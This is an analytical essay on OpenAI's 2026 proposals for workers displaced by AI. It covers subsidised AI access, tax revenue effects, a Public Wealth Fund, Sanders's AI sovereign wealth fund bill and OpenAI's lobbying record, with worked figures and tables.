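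OpenAI estimates that at least 4 million Americans have used ChatGPT to help run, start or plan a business, and notes that business applications have increased since ChatGPT launched in 2022. The estimate includes people who were only planning a business, and the surge in applications began in 2020, more than two years before the launch.

Earlier trials of help for new entrepreneurs had mixed results. Project GATE, a federal experiment that began in 2003, offered free business training to a randomly chosen half of its more than 4,000 applicants. Robert Fairlie, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman found that the training initially helped unemployed people start businesses, but the effect had disappeared after five years. About half of all new American firms close within five years.

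Unemployment insurance is a more immediate obstacle, because the processor could lose her benefits if she works full-time on her business instead of looking for a job. Federal law lets states waive the job-search rules for people who are starting firms, but only a handful of states have such a programme. Extending the programme to every state would probably help displaced workers more than a library of model contracts, and the main cost would be benefits that many of them would have drawn anyway.

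### Who gains from subsidised demand

Salvaggio points out that OpenAI gives state and federal governments no stated role in the entrepreneur idea, and calls the idea "a product pitch, not a policy". His criticism is fair about the AI itself, which OpenAI sells, but applies less to the grants, shared services and contracts, which a government or union could provide whichever model the new firm used. OpenAI's later call for governments to offer founders "compute credits" is closer to a pitch, because OpenAI already gives start-ups credits to win them as customers. If governments provided the credits, taxpayers would cover part of that marketing cost.

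Minutes makes the same complaint about the API credits OpenAI offers researchers, which pay for using its models through other software. It likens them to a coupon for the company's own store. Salvaggio argues more broadly that the public would pay to expand a private company's market.

A voucher can also raise prices. If it is worth $20, companies have no reason to charge subsidised customers less than $20. In 2022 the White House persuaded 20 internet providers to sell fast plans for $30 or less to households in the broadband programme. The programme's $30 subsidy made these plans free for the households, but providers could still collect the full subsidy by charging $30.

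The main reply is that AI prices have been falling too quickly for any seller to rely on a subsidy. Stanford University's AI Index found that the price of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. But falling prices protect the public only if the subsidy falls too. If the law fixed a voucher at $20, companies would gain more from it every year as prices fell, whereas a contract retendered every year would pass on the savings.

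Open procurement addresses the rest of the objection. In 2025 Lehane supported competitive public purchasing and a right for users to take their data and preferences to another service. A legislature could hold OpenAI to both by admitting any supplier that meets the standard, including hosts of open-weight models, and by requiring each one to let users export their work. It should also consider more than the opening price. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to US federal agencies for $1 for a year. Competition produced that price, but an agency that has rebuilt its work around one model will find it expensive to leave when the price goes up.

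### When the tool does the worker's own job

Access to AI helps a worker most when she keeps what she gains from it. A self-employed bookkeeper who works 25% faster can take on more clients. The claims processor was on a salary, so the insurer decided how to use her extra speed, and her own subscription would not have changed that.

The customer-support study illustrates the risk. Novices with the AI assistant soon performed like more experienced agents, which helps novices but makes experience less valuable to an employer. Brynjolfsson's later payroll study found falling employment among the youngest workers in some occupations, including customer service. An assistant can therefore make each agent more productive and reduce how many agents companies hire.

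David Autor and Neil Thompson argued in 2025 that automation's effect on pay and on who can do a job depends on which tasks a machine takes over. If it takes the simple tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so pay tends to rise and fewer people can do the job. If it takes the expert tasks, more people can do the job and pay tends to fall, as happened to taxi drivers once satellite navigation made knowledge of the streets less valuable. Giving every driver free navigation would have let more people become drivers, but it would not have restored the old wage.

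The same limit applies to looking for work. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied applications on a large freelancing site and found that employers used to value a tailored cover letter, because writing one took effort and good workers were more likely to make it. Once AI could write them, employers could learn little from the letters. Galdin and Silbert estimated that without this signal, the site's most able workers would be hired 19% less often and its least able 14% more often. Applicants who lack AI are at a disadvantage, but those who have it gain little over others who also have it.

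OpenAI proposes that employers ask whether AI expands what people can "initiate, decide, create, or own". This would be a useful test for governments too. A subscription alone passes it for a displaced worker who already has customers, savings and a plan. For the claims processor, six months of a $20-a-month service would cost the state $120, about 1% of the $11,700 it would pay her in unemployment benefits. The state could afford to add this to her benefits, which she would still need to pay the rent.

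## Paying for the proposals in a market economy

A $120 AI subscription is one of OpenAI's cheapest proposals. Longer unemployment benefits, wage insurance and pay for family carers would cost billions of dollars a year, and transition insurance alone would cost $16 billion if 1% of workers each claimed $10,000. OpenAI expects AI to disrupt the market economy, but wants to keep it while raising the money for these proposals.

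### What OpenAI leaves to markets

OpenAI credits competition, entrepreneurship and open participation with raising living standards, and believes capitalism, "imperfect as it is", remains effective at turning ingenuity into shared prosperity. Private companies would still build AI, set prices and decide whom to employ, and governments would act where "market forces alone aren't sufficient".

A market can fail to supply something people need, such as private insurance against losing a job to AI. It can also work as intended and leave people poor, for example when competition leads an insurer to replace its claims processors with AI and cut its premiums. Most economists accept a case for public action when insurance markets fail. How much to give people who lose out in a working market is a political judgment, and OpenAI offers no measure of how much is enough.

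Its argument for giving them something depends on who owns companies. Most households share in economic growth mainly through wages, and Gardels notes that the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of all shares. If income moves from wages to profits, most of it will go to people who are already well off. Angelo reports that Altman made a related point to Axios, citing a senior Republican who told him that capitalism had depended on a balance between labour and capital and that AI would give capital far too much leverage.

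### Which ideas move money

| Instrument | OpenAI's ideas | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers | Adaptive safety net; family benefit; payouts from the Public Wealth Fund; subsidised AI; micro-grants | Taxpayers, or whoever puts money into the fund |
| Mandates on employers | None as written; worker voice and portable benefits if a law made them compulsory | Employers at first, then partly workers through lower pay |
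| Incentives | Better benefits; tax credits for keeping and retraining staff | Taxpayers, through employers |
| Voluntary action | Worker voice; 32-hour pilots; portable contributions | Employers that choose to take part |

The transfers account for most of the redistribution, and only the tax proposals and the fund would pay for them. A legislature could adopt everything in the bottom two rows and still leave the claims processor with nothing after she lost her job. Portable accounts without a required contribution also redistribute little, since they mostly change the form of workers' pay.

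The tax proposals are the only compulsory part of the package, but OpenAI gives no rates for them. Nicastro objects to the taxes, and Minutes objects that OpenAI commits no new capital of its own. Both are criticising a plan that, without rates, could cost companies almost any amount.

### What happens to tax revenue when a job disappears

OpenAI warns that AI could increase profits and capital gains while reducing wages, and so "erode the tax base" that funds Social Security, Medicaid, SNAP and housing assistance (quoted in InvestmentNews, *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets*). Individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and the corporate income tax less than a tenth.

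Suppose the insurer eliminates a job that pays $60,000. The payroll tax is 15.3% of wages, split evenly between worker and employer, so the government loses $9,180. The insurer saves the salary and its $4,590 share of the tax, a total of $64,590. If all of that becomes taxable profit, the 21% corporate tax brings in an extra $13,564.

The federal government comes out ahead only if the worker's income tax is left out. A single person with no other income who takes the standard deduction owes $5,020 on $60,000 in 2026. Including that tax brings the total loss to $14,200 and leaves the government $636 worse off, before counting any benefits she receives.

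This calculation assumes that the AI system costs nothing, that the insurer keeps the whole saving, and that the worker finds no other job. It leaves out state taxes and any health or retirement benefits the insurer used to provide. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| What happens | Extra corporate tax | Change in federal revenue | Change for Social Security and Medicare funds |
|---|---|---|---|
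| The whole saving becomes profit | $13,564 | −$636 | −$9,180 |
| The insurer pays $30,000 a year to an AI company that has no taxable profit | $7,264 | −$6,936 | −$9,180 |
| Competition makes the insurer pass on the whole saving in lower premiums | $0 | −$14,200 | −$9,180 |
| The whole saving becomes profit and the worker finds a $40,000 job | $13,564 | +$8,104 | −$3,060 |

The second row is realistic for now. Fortune (2026) noted in June that AI companies' soaring share prices did not yet reflect taxable profits. In the third row, customers would spend their savings from lower premiums, and some of that would become taxable wages and profits elsewhere. In the first row, shareholders would also owe some tax. If the insurer paid them the remaining $51,026, the government might collect about $2,500, because only around a quarter of American corporate shares are in taxable accounts.

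Total federal revenue could therefore hold up fairly well, especially if displaced workers found new jobs. But the loss grows with salary, because income tax takes a larger share of higher wages. Eliminating a $100,000 job costs the government $28,470 and brings in $22,607 of corporate tax, a shortfall of $5,863. AI does office work better than most manual work, so many of the jobs it eliminates could be well paid.

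The loss of revenue for Social Security and Medicare is a more certain problem. Social Security loses $7,440 of the $9,180 in payroll tax and Medicare's hospital fund loses the rest, while the corporate tax goes into general revenue. Medicaid, SNAP and housing assistance depend on general revenue, not the payroll tax. In the first row, general revenue rises by $8,544 even after subtracting the lost income tax, so OpenAI's warning fits Social Security much better than the other three programmes it names.

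### Social Security was already short of money

The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a fiscal watchdog, warned in June 2026 that retirees face a 24% cut in Social Security benefits in 2032. Social Security cannot borrow, so once its reserves run out, the law limits benefits to what its revenue will cover. The main cause is an ageing population. In 1960 about five workers paid into the programme for each person drawing benefits, and now fewer than three do.

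AI would have to eliminate a great many jobs to add a shortfall comparable to the one Social Security already faces. If ten million people lost $60,000 jobs and none of them worked again, Social Security would lose $74 billion a year, less than 5% of the roughly $1.6 trillion it pays out. Congress will have to raise the programme's revenue or cut its benefits even if AI displaces no workers.

Congress could put the extra corporate tax revenue into Social Security. It did something similar in 2011 and 2012, when it temporarily cut the payroll tax by two percentage points and replaced the lost money with general revenue. Doing this permanently would weaken the link between what workers pay in and what they receive. Franklin Roosevelt wanted that link because he thought people would defend a pension they had paid for. A share of corporate tax fixed by law would be harder to cut than an annual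 transfer.

### Taxing profits and capital gains

OpenAI suggests higher taxes on "capital gains at the top" and on corporate income. Congress cut the corporate rate from 35% to 21% starting in 2018, and each percentage point added back would raise roughly $13 billion a year. A rate of 22% would close the $636 gap in the first row of the table. The higher rate would also apply to a supermarket's profits, even if the supermarket had not replaced anyone with AI.

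A capital gain is the profit from selling an asset such as shares. The top federal tax rate on these gains is 23.8%, compared with 37% on wages, but owners pay only when they sell. If they hold the shares until they die, their heirs owe no capital gains tax on the increase in value up to that point. An AI founder could become a billionaire in the year the claims processor loses her job and, without selling any shares, pay no tax on the gain for decades.

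Raising the capital gains tax rate alone could make owners wait longer to sell. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2021 that taxing top earners' gains at 39.6% would reduce federal revenue by $33 billion over ten years. Also ending the exemption for gains held until death would raise $113 billion instead. OpenAI doesn't mention this exemption, so a bill could follow its wording and raise no revenue.

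In April, Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's ideas with those of Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early OpenAI investor, who would tax capital gains like wages and exempt people earning under $100,000 from income tax. The worker earning $60,000 would save $5,020 a year while employed but still pay payroll tax. The exemption would help her least after she lost her job, because she would have little income to exempt.

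OpenAI's "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns" could mean a tax on economic rent, which is profit above the minimum that makes a project worthwhile to investors. If a company invests $100 million, needs an 8% annual return to justify the risk and earns $30 million a year, its rent is $22 million a year. A 40% tax on that rent would take $8.8 million and leave investors with a 21.2% return, so they would still have funded the product. Officials would have to decide how much return a risky AI company needed and how to account for years in which it lost money.

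Revenue from such a tax is also hard to predict. The American windfall tax on oil raised about $80 billion between 1980 and 1988, less than the $393 billion forecast, largely because oil prices fell. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* suggests that tax rates could respond to indicators such as extraordinary returns or a falling wage share. This would let the tax adjust to AI's uncertain economic effects, but a company deciding whether to build a data centre would also have to guess its future tax rate.

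### Taxing automation or rewarding employers who keep staff

A tax on "automated labour" has to be based on something measurable. If employers were taxed for each worker displaced by AI, they would dispute whether AI had caused the layoff, as they would under a safety net reserved for AI job losses. Computing power or tokens would be easier to tax, but hospitals using AI to read scans and students getting help with algebra would pay too. The Tax Foundation argues in Fortune that such taxes penalise adoption and reverse a long move toward broad taxes on income and consumption.

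The US tax code already taxes labour more heavily than machines. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the effective rate was more than 25% on labour and about 5% on equipment and software. One reason is that companies can deduct the full price of most equipment in the year they buy it, a rule that Congress made permanent in 2025. Narrowing the gap between the two rates would reduce the incentive to automate work that a person could do just as well, without requiring lawmakers to define a robot.

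Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found in 2022 that a direct robot tax is worthwhile while people who chose routine occupations before automation are still working. After those workers retire, the tax would mostly make production less efficient, because younger people can choose other careers. Their model supports a temporary tax, provided the next generation can find non-routine work.

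OpenAI would pair higher taxes on capital with credits for companies that "retain, retrain, and invest in workers", according to CFO Dive. Suppose the insurer has 100 workers earning $60,000 each, and five would lose their jobs without a credit. A credit worth 10% of all 100 workers' wages would cost the government $600,000 a year, or at least $120,000 for each job saved.

Congress could reduce the waste by limiting the credit to jobs at risk, but employers would then have a reason to exaggerate the risk. The pandemic's Employee Retention Credit attracted so many dubious claims that the IRS stopped processing new ones in September 2023, and it cost more than $230 billion, well over twice the original estimates. Paying only for completed training would at least leave workers better trained if the employer later dismissed them.

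### Would higher taxes drive investment away?

Nicastro cites research published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that links higher corporate taxes to less research spending and fewer patents. He also expects higher capital gains taxes to discourage investment in start-ups. If he is right, the taxes would shrink the gains that OpenAI wants to share.

The 2017 tax cut gives some idea of how much corporate taxes affect investment. A 2024 review by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick found that corporate investment rose by about 11%. Wages eventually rose by less than $1,000 per worker a year. Corporate tax revenue initially fell by about 40%, and the cut did not come close to paying for itself. The review also found that letting companies deduct investments immediately encouraged more investment per dollar of lost revenue than lowering the tax rate did.

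Congress could therefore raise the rate and lose relatively little investment if it kept the immediate deductions. But those deductions are partly why software is taxed so lightly compared with workers. Congress should keep them if it mainly wants AI investment, and cut them back if it mainly wants to slow the replacement of workers.

Some profits can also leave the country. An AI company can assign the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have the American business pay to use it. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they earned outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015. A 15% global minimum tax was supposed to limit this, but in January 2026 the countries behind it agreed to exempt American multinationals from most of its rules.

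Data centres are harder to move once companies have built them. Property tax from data centres helped Loudoun County in Virginia lower residents' taxes in 2025, according to Fortune. Customers are even less mobile. A tax based on where a company sells its services would apply to an AI firm with American clients wherever it kept its patents, although the clients might pay part of it through higher prices.

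Economists use the term "incidence" for who ultimately bears a tax. When a corporate tax reduces investment, workers have less equipment and earn less, so they bear some of the burden. Congress's tax analysts assign about a quarter of the corporate tax burden to workers in the long run. Clemens Fuest, Andreas Peichl and Sebastian Siegloch put the share at about half in a 2018 study of local business taxes in Germany.

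Replacing the $9,180 of payroll tax with corporate tax would therefore cost workers between about $2,300 and $4,600 in lower wages. Most economists think workers bear nearly all of the payroll tax, including the employer's half, so the shift would still move at least half the burden to owners, though less than the full $9,180 that a reader of OpenAI's proposal might expect.

### Who would put money into the Public Wealth Fund

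The Next Web (2026) reported that AI companies would supply part of the fund's initial money, whereas The Decoder reported that OpenAI had not explained the financing. The Decoder is right, because in the passage that Gardels reproduces, OpenAI wants policymakers and AI companies to "work together to determine how to best seed the Fund". AI companies would therefore help decide who pays, but the passage does not oblige them to contribute.

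OpenAI says the fund could buy long-term assets in both AI companies and the many other firms that adopt AI. This is wiser than buying only AI companies' shares, since the largest gains may go to insurers and retailers that use AI at low cost. But a government that bought these assets with tax revenue would have less to spend on displaced workers, and one that borrowed would gain only if the shares earned more than the interest on its debt. Donated or confiscated shares would avoid both problems but shift the cost to the companies' existing owners.

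### What a national dividend would be worth

The Next Web compares the proposal to the Alaska Permanent Fund. Alaska amended its constitution in 1976 to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties, and it has paid residents an annual dividend since 1982. The fund is worth more than $89 billion, or about $120,000 for each of roughly 740,000 residents. A national fund would have to divide its returns among about 340 million people.

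| Fund | Value | 5% of the value, per resident |
|---|---|---|
| A 5% stake in OpenAI, at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $6 |
| A 5% stake in all the companies in Sanders's plan | $700 billion | $103 |
| A 50% stake in the same companies | $7 trillion | $1,029 |
| Alaska Permanent Fund | $89 billion | About $6,000 |

Alaskans received only $1,000 each in 2025, because most of what the state withdraws from the fund pays for public services. They received $3,284 in 2022. Legislators set the dividend each year and weigh it against spending on schools and roads, so a national dividend would be an unreliable income even if its fund performed well. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's payments increased part-time work but did not reduce overall employment, which fits the modest effects on work in most cash trials.

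Even the largest version would replace little lost pay. Americans earned almost $12 trillion in wages in 2024, according to Zuckerman (2026) in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*. A $7 trillion fund paying out 5% would distribute $350 billion, about 3% of those wages. The claims processor and the chief executive who dismissed her would each receive $1,029, which is 2% of the processor's old salary.

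Fortune (2026) asked in July how the government would earn income from its AI investments. If the companies paid no dividends, because they kept their profits or made none, the fund would have to sell shares to pay citizens. Selling 5% of its holding every year would reduce a 50% stake to about 30% after ten years. Congress would have to choose between keeping control of the companies and making regular payments.

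*OpenAI Says Not to Worry About UBI, Because It Has Another Idea*, by Wilkins, objects from the left that the fund would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. He would prefer universal health care, food and housing that do not depend on share prices. A fund can smooth its payments, as Alaska does by basing withdrawals on the fund's average value over five years. If the value fell by 40% in one year after four stable ones, the next withdrawal would fall by 8%.

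The fund might also do best when workers most need it. If AI replaces a great deal of labour, profits should rise, and so should the dividend. If AI disappoints investors, fewer people should lose their jobs to it. This protection fails if AI shares crash and cause an ordinary recession, or if competition among AI companies keeps profits low while their products replace workers. Wilkins is right that the fund could not replace unemployment insurance, which pays more to people who have lost their jobs.

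Nicastro worries, conversely, that a government would manage the money badly. He cites $1.48 trillion of debt in state and local pension plans and Social Security's approaching insolvency. Those shortfalls arose mostly because governments promised benefits without collecting enough to pay for them. An AI fund that paid out only a fixed percentage of its value would involve no such promises. Social Security also holds only federal bonds, so its record is little evidence of how well officials choose stocks. Nicastro's concern about political control is stronger, because a president or Congress could direct the fund to invest in favoured companies.

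### Trump, Sanders and Altman on public stakes

Altman first proposed government stakes in AI companies to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to The Next Web. The idea became prominent in public debate in June 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders had just announced a plan for the public to own a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, and Altman asked to meet him. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* that Altman told Sanders he also wanted the public to own shares but couldn't support 50%.

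President Trump told reporters on 5 June that Americans could become partners in AI's success, and called the idea "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). His administration had already taken a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred giving people a stake to sending them cash, according to Tom's Hardware. Trump has not set a percentage or explained how citizens would receive the returns.

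Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call (2026). Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI operations. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, describes a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, that would use the shares' voting rights to block decisions harmful to the public.

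Sanders's office is only partly right that the companies, and not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. Taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but a 40% fall would cut the fund by $2.8 trillion and reduce the dividend from $1,029 to $617 if the payout rate stayed the same. The bill could also face a long court case, since the Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress can tax the ownership of property such as shares without dividing the burden among the states by population.

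OpenAI then offered a much smaller stake. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the government would hold the shares through a new public wealth vehicle and pay nothing for them. According to Tom's Hardware, other AI companies were meant to contribute too, but none had indicated it would. Altman's version is voluntary, so a company could wait to see whether its competitors gave up 5% first.

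| | OpenAI's paper, April | OpenAI's reported offer, July | Sanders's bill, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | Undecided | Donated shares | Compulsory tax paid in shares |
| Public share of each company | None specified | 5% | 50% |
| Control over companies | None specified | None reported | Voting shares held by a public commission |
| Payment to citizens | Possible | None reported | About $1,000 a year at first |

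Critics on the right think that owning shares in AI companies would corrupt the government's judgment. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) argues that officials would have reason to make sure the companies never failed. Even a 5% stake would create a conflict, because the government would lose about $4.3 billion if a safety rule reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth. Analysts quoted by The Center Square also expect Sanders's bill to push AI companies overseas. A one-time tax on existing shares is harder to escape than an annual tax, but founders might start their next company elsewhere if they expected Congress to repeat the tax.

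Supporters on the left want the government to have the influence that worries Kimball. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that the government's deals have "civic dividends" that critics overlook. A diversified fund without voting rights would limit the conflict of interest but give the public no say in how companies use AI. If legislators mainly want money for displaced workers, they can raise it through taxes without the government owning shares.

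Sanders's bill will lapse with this Congress in January. The incoming Democratic majorities may be more open to a new version. Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reports that progressives are already considering how they would use government stakes after the 2028 election. Trump could accept OpenAI's shares much sooner if the two sides agreed on terms, but he would need Congress to pass a law before sending the returns to citizens.

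Higher taxes could take longer. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) points out that Congress acted quickly to rescue banks in 2008 and provide pandemic relief in 2020. Both laws relied on borrowed money rather than a major tax increase. In a sudden wave of AI layoffs, Congress would probably borrow again and decide later whether companies, shareholders or workers should repay the debt.

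## Checking whether OpenAI and governments have followed through

OpenAI can favour wage insurance or a Public Wealth Fund for years without giving anything up. It would show more commitment by endorsing a bill, saying who should pay, making a promise of its own, spending money on the ideas, or lobbying for its published proposals. Governments are simpler to check. They have followed through if they have passed a law and funded it.

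| Test | What would pass | OpenAI's record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named bill | Public support for a specific worker bill, such as Wyden's | Names three state safety measures; no worker bill |
| Funding source | A tax with a rate, or a levy with a named payer | Lists kinds of tax; gives no rates |
| Company commitment | A sum or target, with a date | AI training for 10 million Americans by 2030, promised in 2025; a reported offer of 5% of its shares |
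| Money spent | Grants or pilots that test the worker ideas | $1 million shared by 14 projects, half of them on economic support |
| Matching lobbying | A campaign for worker bills | Most developed plans are for safety and data centres |

### The grants and the Workshop

When it published the paper, OpenAI offered fellowships, research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in API credits. It also planned to hold discussions at the OpenAI Workshop, a new venue in Washington due to open in May. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and closed the inbox. OpenAI kept the application form, *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), open until 28 June and asked applicants to name the proposal they would "develop, evaluate, or challenge".

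OpenAI announced the 14 winners on 17 August. They share $1 million, an average of about $71,000 each, plus the credits, which cost OpenAI less than their face value. All are organisations, and the announcement lists no individual fellowships. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, notes that the American recipients come from across the political spectrum.

Seven of the projects deal with income, benefits, taxes or ownership, and some address gaps in OpenAI's April paper. The American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute will run a joint commission that matches signs of disruption to policy responses, which is needed to set a trigger. The Progressive Policy Institute will design benefits tied to the person rather than the job and prototype "livelihood insurance", which would pay out when a whole occupation changes. Workers would not have to prove that AI took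 their jobs, but the scheme would depend on occupational statistics that are slow to appear and limited. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore will use AI agents to simulate how households respond to government payments, and check the results against what people did under earlier policies.

None of the 14 funded projects is a trial of wage insurance or a 32-hour week. At $10,000 per worker, the average grant would cover wage insurance for seven people, so the grants can fund designs and estimates but little evidence from real workers. No union received a grant.

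The Tax Foundation, which has criticised taxes on automation, will assess ways to replace lost revenue. OpenAI deserves some credit for paying a critic of one of its ideas, although this criticism could also save the company money. The results of all 14 projects are due in 2027. Legislators can then check whether the tax study includes revenue estimates and whether the commission gives a numerical threshold.

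The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, gives away much more. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes $50 million in grants to 163 nonprofits in community services, the arts and local journalism. Some of these nonprofits help people claim housing or disability benefits, but the grants do not test the April proposals. The foundation's Economic Futures programme is a more likely source of money for a proper trial, because its funding is meant to cover worker transition, jobs and skills.

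### What survived in the June agenda

On 3 June, two months after the paper, OpenAI published a policy agenda covering the areas where it was most actively engaging with governments.

| Idea in April | Treatment in June | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Worker voice | Labour organisations help with training and regional AI hubs | A formal say in how employers use AI |
| Efficiency dividends | None | The whole idea |
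| Portable benefits | Named in one sentence | Accounts and contributions |
| Adaptive safety nets | Named in the same sentence | Triggers, cash and wage insurance |
| Human-centred work | Data to help workers find such jobs | The family benefit |
| AI-first entrepreneurs | AI tools, technical support and training for small firms | Micro-grants and model contracts |
| Right to AI | Affordable access to useful AI | The claim that access is a right |
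| Public Wealth Fund | Named in the same sentence | Investments and payouts |
| Modern tax base | "Tax modernization", in the same sentence | Capital gains and corporate taxes |

In its agenda, OpenAI "supports" training, AI literacy and help for small businesses, but it is only "committed to working with policymakers to develop" a larger plan that "contemplates" portable benefits, tax changes, wealth funds and adaptive safety nets. Those four ideas include nearly everything that would give the claims processor money after she lost her job. A short agenda will contain less detail than a 13-page paper, and OpenAI calls its list incomplete.

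OpenAI is far more specific about safety. It backs California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and it wants Congress to require a particular federal centre to test the most capable models. On jobs, by contrast, it supports "workforce transparency measures" without naming a bill. These measures could include the Warner-Hawley bill on reporting AI layoffs.

In the agenda's pages on data centres, OpenAI supports incentives for project labour agreements, which set pay and conditions with building unions before construction starts. It proposes nothing similar for office workers whose employers buy its models.

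### Lehane's essays and the plans for a new Congress

Two days before the midterm elections, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that OpenAI would start a new policy campaign right after the vote. Chris Lehane and his team had been stockpiling proposals since August, some of them repackaged. They wanted to begin during the lame-duck session of Congress, which opened on 9 November, and to influence the 2028 presidential candidates.

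The campaign has four parts. OpenAI plans to push Congress more aggressively for mandatory safeguards, which Lehane calls "speed limits", on the most powerful systems. It will propose state legislation giving residents a meaningful say in how companies build data centres and what the community receives. It also wants the United States to shape global standards. On work, VandeHei and Allen say OpenAI is still developing ideas for supporting people through disruption, widening access to training and making it easier to start a business.

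Anton Leicht complained in April that changes this large need heavy political work. OpenAI now plans some of this work, but mostly on other subjects. It may draft a law that gives people who live near a data centre a say, but it has only suggested that employers listen to their employees.

In *2028*, published the day after the election, Lehane (2026) compares the next presidential race to that of 1932, when industrialisation had left many Americans feeling powerless and Franklin Roosevelt offered a new social contract. He sets five questions for candidates, starting with how they will keep AI safe and people in control. He cites polling, without naming the pollster, in which 66% of voters support continued AI development, including 53% who want stronger safeguards, and 24% favour a pause. Together, 77% want either stronger safeguards or a pause.

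Lehane wants candidates to restore people's control over their lives by getting them to use AI, and he rejects "shielding them" from it. But Roosevelt's social contract included a good deal of shielding. The Social Security Act of 1935 created old-age pensions and unemployment insurance, and neither required workers to learn a new technology.

Lehane's earlier essay for midterm candidates, *How to Win as an AI Populist*, is more concrete. He calls for guaranteed access to a basic level of AI for every American before 2030. He also proposes a national goal of a $147,000 income for a secure middle-class life, about 75% above the 2024 median household income, and wants the most productive users of AI to share in the value they create for their employers.

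His boldest suggestion is a corporate structure in which the public owns roughly a third of an AI company. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, a third would be worth $284 billion, compared with $42.6 billion for the stake the company reportedly offered the government in July. Lehane cites the roughly 30% of OpenAI allocated to its foundation as a precedent. But citizens do not elect the foundation's board and have no claim to dividends from it, so the foundation's stake is public ownership only in a loose sense.

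Both are personal essays, and Lehane said explicitly that he was giving the midterm advice in his personal capacity. The essays show what OpenAI's chief lobbyist finds persuasive but don't bind the company, which has never adopted the one-third figure in its published agenda.

### Lobbying and political money

Salvaggio doubts the Right to AI partly because of OpenAI's record on SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that included a public computing cluster. The bill would also have required developers of the largest models to undergo outside audits and report safety incidents. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, arguing that such rules should be federal and that a state law could drive talent out of California.

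He objected to the safety rules, so his objection is weak evidence that OpenAI opposes public computing. SB 53, which OpenAI now supports, also revived the plan for the cluster. Salvaggio's comparison is more useful as a warning about timing, because OpenAI proposed audits and incident reporting in April 2026, less than two years after opposing a bill that would have required both. OpenAI could also resist the worker proposals once a legislature attaches duties and penalties to them.

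OpenAI spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from $1.76 million in 2024. The 2025 figure is three times the cash it has given the 14 research projects. Companies must file quarterly lobbying reports that list the bills they discussed, but they don't have to say which side they took. The report for the last three months of 2026 is due on 20 January 2027. If OpenAI lists Wyden's unemployment bill, a journalist or legislator would have to ask the company whether it supported or opposed the bill.

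OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on frontier safety once a federal system exists. Its June agenda limits this to laws on the same safety risks. A broader override could cancel state rules on automated hiring or dismissal, so OpenAI's position on the scope of any federal bill would be a good test of its interest in workers.

The largest sums came from an executive's own money. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future. A super PAC is a political group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation or a halt to building data centres. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator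 who sponsored the RAISE Act, one of the three measures OpenAI says it supports.

OpenAI replies that it does not fund super PACs itself and that its staff are free to make their own donations. The legal distinction is fair, but voters in Bores's district saw the advertisements rather than the policy agenda. By October, Brockman was reportedly withdrawing his support after a backlash. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributes this to pressure from staff, drawing on internal Slack messages.

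This was a form of worker voice, and it seems to have succeeded without a committee or a union. OpenAI's researchers have leverage because they are expensive to replace and could find work at a rival within days, whereas a claims processor who objected to her employer's political donations would not have that leverage.

### An executive's remarks on Social Security

On 25 August 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote on X that Social Security was "accounting fraud, whose debt is coming due and is coming due fast". He said the programme may have been reasonable for people facing a depression and a world war, but told younger Americans that "unwinding the great fraud" was their job. Common Dreams quotes the post at length.

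OpenAI had argued almost the opposite in April, when it listed Social Security among the programmes whose funding needed protection from AI. David Segal, a former Rhode Island legislator, pointed out that the industry also promised enormous productivity gains from AI, which was hard to reconcile with the claim that society could not afford to pay old people $2,000 a month.

"Fraud" is also the wrong word, because Social Security's trustees publish its expected shortfall every year. Ball is right that younger workers will bear much of the cost of closing that shortfall, but they could bear it through higher taxes as well as lower benefits.

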